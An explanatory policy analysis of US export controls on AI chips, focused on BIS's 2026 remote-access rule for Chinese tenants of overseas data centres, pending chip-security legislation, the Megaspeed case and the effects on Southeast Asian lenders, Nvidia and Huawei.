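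### Whether export law covers a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, lets the government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items (goods, software and technology). Computing power rented over a network is a service and does not fit easily into these categories. The act also controls American support, including services, for weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence, but those controls do not cover ordinary commercial rentals.

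BIS wrote the November rule to stay within these limits by controlling the chips. Its position is strong for new shipments, because BIS has long restricted exports by end use. Its position is weaker when a data centre that already has its chips takes on a Chinese tenant, because an operator could argue that renting out computing power is the same end use regardless of the customer.

A court may not decide the question soon. Congress exempted export controls from the law under which companies usually challenge federal regulations. An operator could still sue on the ground that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but such a claim is difficult to win. The operator could instead wait and raise the argument if BIS tried to penalise it.

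The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of this uncertainty. In the version that Lawler (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding to the annual defence bill in June, it would define remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection. The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". BIS could then regulate the login itself, which would make three practical differences:

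- It could restrict rentals in American data centres, where the November rule does not apply.
- It would not need a new shipment or transfer before it could act on chips already in Johor.
- It might be able to penalise a tenant that was merely careless.

Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting foreign entities from using controlled items remotely without a licence. But it also says the Commerce Department "would be able to" regulate such access, so the bill's effect would depend on the rules BIS wrote. The law would not make it easier to identify a tenant's owner or collect a fine in Malaysia.

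The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has not voted on it.

### The annual defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The negotiated text, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, includes three export-control bills: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

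The defence bill does deal with remote access, however. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that it would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). BIS has just issued such a rule, so the bill's main effect may be to stop this administration or a later one from withdrawing it, perhaps as part of a deal with Beijing.

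The Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on AI chips that companies send abroad. It first appeared in May 2025 with a deadline of 180 days for location verification, as the text in US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows. A House committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a slower and more flexible version for the defence bill in June. If Congress enacted that timetable at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to:

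1. report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027;
2. propose regulations by late September 2027;
3. issue a final rule by the end of 2027.

Under Huizenga's version, the department could choose among on-site audits, regular statements from reliable companies that they still control all their chips, and location checks based on signal delay. It could require stricter methods in countries with a higher risk of diversion. It could also keep a register of each chip's location and current end user, which would give BIS the list it needs for random inspections.

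The same version would not direct the department to require changes to the chips' hardware, or a "kill switch" that could disable them remotely. In 2025, Foster had wanted chips that would not start without the right licence. Leaving out such controls protects honest customers from having their chips disabled by a mistake or a hacker, but BIS could discover a smuggled chip and be unable to stop it from working.

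Huizenga's text directs the department to study ways of finding out whether chips have been "illegally diverted or accessed", but the security requirement that follows covers only diversion, not remote access. A neocloud could therefore secretly rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese company and still comply with that requirement, provided the chips stayed in Johor.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would put into law, for 18 months, the existing policy against selling the most advanced chips to China. Before approving exports of weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not help unauthorised users get remote access, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), who sponsored the bill.

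As of 9 December the House had not voted on the final text, but could do so that week. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. It also reported that Nvidia, with White House support, had led lobbying that got another chip bill removed from the previous year's defence bill. This year Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, approved the three measures before leading a public hearing with Jensen Huang.

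### The dispute over Commerce's conduct

Under existing law, BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List as soon as it had reasonable cause for concern. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not list the company until 24 November 2026, about 17 months later.

In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Caputo and Curi (2026) blame Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for part of the delay. Their six unnamed sources said President Trump approved action against suspected diversion three times, in May, August and on 5 November 2026, and that Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, resisted each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that the measures would start a trade war with China and, after Trump decided to go ahead, offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted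 Lutnick in an earlier meeting that day, but did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

Bessent has publicly confirmed part of this account. He said that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments and the U.S. Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Formally, a committee of several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the listings, so it can slow them down even when outnumbered.

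Bessent's statement is good evidence that the departments disagreed for months, but the claim that Lutnick defied the president rests on the unnamed sources. The difference matters because China's control over rare earths gave Lutnick a defensible reason for caution, and a cabinet member may argue for caution until the president decides. Trump has said that he understands both sides, and one of the unnamed officials said Lutnick had previously met Trump privately to change his mind. Trump's earlier approvals may therefore have been less final than the other officials believed.

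Rogelberg recounts a similar dispute over a rental, reported by the New York Times. When officials asked Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, Kessler said Lutnick was concerned that cancelling it would stop a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Rogelberg's questions.

In November, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Lutnick to provide records on the Megaspeed inquiry by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). They wanted to know whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department.

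According to the two departments' public chronology, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after BIS's visit to Megaspeed in June 2025, which suggests that the case moved to prosecutors instead of ending. The chronology contains no allegation of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. It also doesn't show whether Nvidia approached the investigators or why BIS waited so long to list Megaspeed. Agencies sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew of BIS's interest because agents had visited it and interviewed Alice Huang.

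The government moved quickly once the affair became public. BIS announced the remote-access rule 11 days after the November meeting and listed Megaspeed eight days after that. Shortly before BIS announced the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said it could help the department answer its critics. Trump then went further than the rule. He said on 20 November that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised "tremendous penalties". EconoTimes reports that he gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

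## What Chinese companies and the region do when access is cut

Over the next year or two, cutting off rented chips would probably slow Chinese AI developers more than it would help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Buyers already wait months for Chinese chips, so the chipmakers would gain customers but have few extra chips to sell them. Nvidia's allies warn that a cutoff would help the chipmakers more than it would slow the developers. They could still be right later in the decade if the added demand helps the chipmakers expand.

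By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for about three weeks. It had visibly affected deliveries and loans, but it was too early for any effect on Chinese models.

### The first three weeks

On 12 November, four days before BIS announced the rule, The Business Times carried a Reuters report that some Chinese AI companies had contacted data-centre operators abroad about reserving Nvidia chips. The companies feared that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to restrict remote use.

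The 90-day grace period covers only existing services, so a reservation helped only if the chips were already running. A company that took over installed chips in Johor before 19 November could keep using them until 17 February. Signing early for servers due in January did not help.

The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment. An industry insider described the halt as temporary in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), but nobody has given an end date.

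The halt also affects buyers with no Chinese customers, because most shipments to these countries now need a licence regardless of who the tenants are. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that "no one knows how to apply for this license". In early December neoclouds were still scrambling for licences, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

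ByteDance's possible withdrawal from its project with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia is the closest thing to a reported departure. Two people told the Financial Times that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project and that ByteDance might drop the plan. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, gives a milder account, in which banks were asking further questions about a $480 million loan to Aolani.

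### Huawei and other domestic chips

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies would need computing equal to about 1 million H100s to replace everything they rent abroad in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, using Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Replacing the rentals would therefore take about 12 such sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that the site has about 7 per cent as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. By these figures, Colossus 2 alone has slightly more computing than Chinese companies rent abroad.

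Horinger also needs more electricity than B200 servers would for the same work. Its computers draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a B200 server draws about 0.8. China has plenty of electricity, so this is a smaller problem than the shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects the site to grow by 60,000 H100-equivalents to reach 141,000 in early 2028. That increase is about 3 per cent of what IFP expected Chinese companies to add to their foreign rentals by the end of 2027.

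Newer chips will help, but less than one would expect from their quantity. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. If each performs 55 to 75 per cent below an H100, as in Garcia Herrero's benchmark, the site would equal 40,000 to 72,000 H100s, less than the equivalent of about 91,000 that ByteDance planned with Aolani.

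A single site cannot show how much Huawei produces. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly 25 times less total computing than Nvidia. Prices give a rough idea of what this means:

1. The hardware in ByteDance's plan would have cost about $27,500 per H100-equivalent.
2. At that price, Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion would buy about 3.9 million H100-equivalents.
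3. One twenty-fifth of that is about 160,000 per quarter.

At that rate, Huawei would need more than a year and a half to replace the rented computing, even if it had no other customers.

Memory limits how fast Huawei can expand. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and U.S. controls restrict its sale to China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories make more. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia an advantage of about 100 times in total computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

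The same multiplication for 2026 gives a gap of about 200 times, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 25 times. Huawei is probably still using foreign memory that it stockpiled before the controls. If so, its output could stall when the stockpile runs out, just as more Chinese developers need its chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, is similarly pessimistic about Huawei. It calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output.

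Developers can train models on domestic chips, but the software makes it harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to accept these drawbacks when they cannot get Western chips. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed one of its models, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. The best evidence that developers can overcome these problems is Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

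A company that loses training capacity abroad can offset some of the loss by moving inference to domestic chips, but only if it was still running inference on Nvidia chips in China, which it could then use for training.

### H200s under the January 2026 rule

Nvidia's H200 is the most convenient substitute because it runs the software Chinese developers already use and companies can install it in China. BIS can license it for China under its January 2026 rule. If ten Chinese companies each bought the reported maximum of 75,000 chips, they would have 750,000 H100-equivalents, or three-quarters of what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that Chinese chipmakers could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029.

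Sales need approval from both Washington and Beijing, and neither publishes a count of the chips it has approved. Reuters reported in January that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. In February Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from these chips and did not know whether China would allow the imports. Nine months later, Nvidia's revenue forecast still excluded China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist.

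The remote-access rule could lead Beijing to reconsider turning away H200s. Doing so hurt Chinese developers less while they could rent Blackwells in Johor. Now that renting is harder, they have more reason to ask for H200s, and the Chinese government has to choose between supporting their model development and protecting Huawei's sales. A large increase in H200 imports would suggest that Beijing considers the shortage serious. It would also weaken the effect of the November rule and shrink Huawei's captive market.

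### Data centres in other regions

The remote-access requirement also applies in Japan and Europe. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that the rule may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland. In South Korea, lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud, needs a licence for a site intended for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, according to AsiaOne. PaleBlueDot was seeking about $600 million for the project.

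These countries still have an advantage over Malaysia. A neocloud in Japan or Finland needs no country licence for its other customers' chips, so it needs only one application to take on a large Chinese tenant. BIS might also look more favourably on a provider in a country with a lower risk of diversion.

The Gulf is a less promising place for Chinese developers to rent chips. Exporters have needed U.S. licences to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since November 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips for one company in each country, subject to security and reporting requirements. A Gulf company that rented those chips to a Chinese developer without permission would risk its future supply.

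Small rentals cannot replace large ones. The threshold allows at most 757 H100s per rental, so Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate rentals to replace 1 million H100-equivalents, and none of them would be much use for training a large model.

The rule still does not cover data centres in the United States, but Chinese tenants there would have to compete with American developers for the chips, and Congress may close this option too.

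### Data-centre operators and their lenders

Lenders have reacted faster than tenants because they are repaid from rent, which tenants won't pay if the chips never arrive. Bloomberg reported on 25 November that banks and funds had slowed or paused loans for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) puts four named loans at a total of $7.8 billion. Faisal knew of no cancelled deal. The table adds a fifth loan, to the Indonesian neocloud Zankore.

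| Borrower | Loan | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Delayed due diligence |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | Banks cannot sell parts of the loan to other lenders |
| Aolani | $480 million | More questions from banks |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank pulled out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | One fund pulled out |

Some of the banks' reluctance predates the rule. At least nine bankers had privately expressed concern about lending for Chinese remote access by January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Asia Bankers Fear US Scrutiny of Loans Involving Chips, China* (2026). Zankore's banks had aimed to finish selling parts of its loan by the end of October, before BIS announced the rule. Faisal (2026) reports in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* that they failed even though Nvidia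 had promised to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold computing capacity for six years. The two sides had not settled the terms of that promise. The rule has given the banks another reason to hesitate, because they are now asking whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia.

Banks are also changing their terms. Citigroup and JPMorgan added export-control conditions to a loan for Bridge, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may withhold money for chips until the borrower shows a U.S. licence. An operator that loses a large tenant may still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest, so a failed contract can cost it far more than the exit fee the tenant pays.

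Bridge and DayOne are especially exposed because so much of their business depends on ByteDance. CFi.CN reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, has paused its plan to list shares in the United States. Garcia Herrero expects operators with Chinese links to suffer both because their main tenants' computing requires licences and because the operators themselves don't qualify for the exemption for American buyers. Bridge might qualify, since it belongs to the American firm Bain Capital. But the exemption depends on who receives the chips, so it may not help if a non-American neocloud owns the servers in Bridge's building.

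ByteDance's own borrowing looks safer. Its $29.6 billion loan for projects outside China is unsecured, according to PYMNTS's *ByteDance Lands $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Advances*, so the banks are relying on the company's overall finances for repayment. An empty building in Johor would hurt the landlord's lenders much more than ByteDance's.

Banks are still lending in the region. Dealogic, a financial data company, counts $36.9 billion raised for data centres in Asia Pacific between the start of 2026 and 2 December, the highest annual total since 2021. Only the last two weeks of that period came after the rule took effect, so the total mostly reflects decisions lenders made before then.

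### Whether buildings will stand empty

In *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, Wong (2026) argues that the loan freeze and Nvidia's shipment halt could turn the boom into a bust, leaving stranded assets, which are investments that lose their value before they have paid for themselves. Wong calls this a "coordinated pincer movement", but the banks and Nvidia more likely reacted separately to the same rule.

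The owner of a finished data centre with chips is in a better position than the owner of one still under construction, because other customers want its power connection and working servers. Suppose a neocloud in Johor rents 1,000 B200s to a Chinese company at $3 per chip per hour and has to cut that to 333 chips. It loses about $17.5 million a year in revenue if the other 667 stand idle, but only about $5.8 million if it can rent them to someone else for $2 an hour each. A company with an empty building and no licence can rent out only space and power.

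American cloud companies could take over some of that space. Their exemption from the country licence gives them an advantage over local neoclouds, and they could demand lower rents from landlords who have lost Chinese tenants. But the remote-access requirement applies to them too, so they would have to fill the buildings mostly with other customers. There is little evidence yet that they are taking over space, partly because most Chinese tenants have until February to leave.

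Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert, told Yicai Global that operators may also install Chinese chips or look for customers outside China, though the Chinese chips still need time to mature. Huawei would struggle to supply Malaysia while developers in China are waiting for the same chips.

Thailand has a lot of investment at stake. This year it approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) ByteDance project to add servers for TikTok. ByteDance could still spend much of that money, because storing and delivering videos does not require Blackwells.

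### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia can probably absorb the loss of rentals by Chinese companies. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, TechSpot reports, but that is far more than Nvidia stands to lose. The figure includes some revenue from Taiwan and China, and most of the chips that companies buy through Singapore never enter the country.

A better estimate starts from the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that IFP expected Chinese companies to add to their foreign rentals by the end of 2027. At $27,500 each, they would cost about $50 billion, or $10 billion a quarter over five quarters. That is about 8 per cent of the $130 billion that Nvidia expects to earn in its current quarter. About two-thirds of that spending would be for Southeast Asia if the region kept its present share.

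Nvidia's actual loss from these rentals should be smaller. Server makers keep part of the price, newer chips cost less for the same computing power, and Nvidia can sell many of the chips to other customers. But the calculation leaves out sales to local customers in the four countries, which the shipment halt has also stopped. If that halt lasts, it could cost Nvidia more than losing the Chinese tenants would have.

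Nvidia reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended in October, about twice as much as a year earlier. It issued its $130 billion forecast the day after BIS announced the rule. The forecast has a margin of 3 per cent either way, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). The forecast was higher than analysts had expected, which suggests that Nvidia was confident of finding other buyers. The company may also have had too little time to work out the rule's effects.

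### Chipmakers' gains against developers' losses

Without any rentals, IFP's forecast of China's total computing at the end of 2027 would fall by about a third, from 8.8 million H100-equivalents to 6 million. China's computing would still grow by 30 per cent from its 2026 level, instead of nearly doubling.

IFP expected chips designed in China to supply about 35 per cent of the 2027 total, or 3.1 million H100-equivalents. To make up the difference, Chinese chipmakers would have to supply another 2.8 million, nearly doubling that figure within about a year. IFP's estimate of Chinese supply is already higher than Epoch AI's figures for Huawei suggest. Chinese chipmakers lack enough memory for that many chips, and extra demand cannot fix the shortage that quickly.

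This is a worst case for the developers, because BIS may license some rentals and Beijing may let in more H200s. Either would reduce the developers' losses and the number of customers who have to turn to Huawei.

The chipmakers' gains would come more slowly. With a captive market, Huawei can charge more and invest the profits in new factories. Engineers who have to use Ascend chips will report bugs and write the missing software, which makes the chips more attractive to the next customer. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese companies will build domestic computing centres next year even if progress is slower and returns are lower, because none dares to fall behind. This supports both sides of the argument, because the companies would train models more slowly but their orders would help the chipmakers.

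Some of this growth would have happened anyway. Before the rule, China's industry ministry was aiming for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to Hart. If the target is for 16-bit computing, it equals the capacity of about 10 million H100s. Only growth beyond what Beijing was already paying for would count as a gain from the cutoff.

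Whether a cutoff would mainly help China's chipmakers depends on the time frame. Until about 2028, the shortage of memory makes it hard for them to increase output much in response. After that, they might gain a lot if years of forced use of their chips had fixed their software and paid for new factories. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to keep improving faster, and Huawei's LogicFolding, a way of stacking circuits that the company hopes will help it catch up, will not appear in an Ascend chip until 2030.

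### Figures that would tell more

The quality of Chinese models in early 2027 will be poor evidence of whether the rule is working. Training a large model can take two or three months, and many companies can keep using their rented chips until 17 February, so better models may have been trained before the companies lost access. Worse models could have other causes, because Washington and American AI companies are also acting against smuggled chips and the use of American models' answers for training, as Parekh points out.

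Garcia Herrero lists several earlier signs to watch, including rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, licences for Chinese tenants and cancelled leases. They are most useful in combination:

- **Rental prices in Johor and China.** If prices fell in Johor and rose in China, Chinese companies would probably be losing access without finding a substitute. If prices rose in both places, a general shortage of chips would be a more likely explanation.
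- **Malaysia's server imports and BIS licences.** A recovery in imports without licences for Chinese tenants would suggest that other customers were taking the space, or that someone was evading the rule. If BIS approved many Chinese rentals, the recovery might simply mean that business had resumed.
- **Huawei's output and HBM supply.** More orders would show that demand had shifted to Huawei. Only a rise in the number of finished chips beyond earlier projections would show that the cutoff had helped it produce more.
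- **H200 deliveries to China.** These would show how far Beijing was willing to sacrifice Huawei's sales to keep its AI developers supplied.
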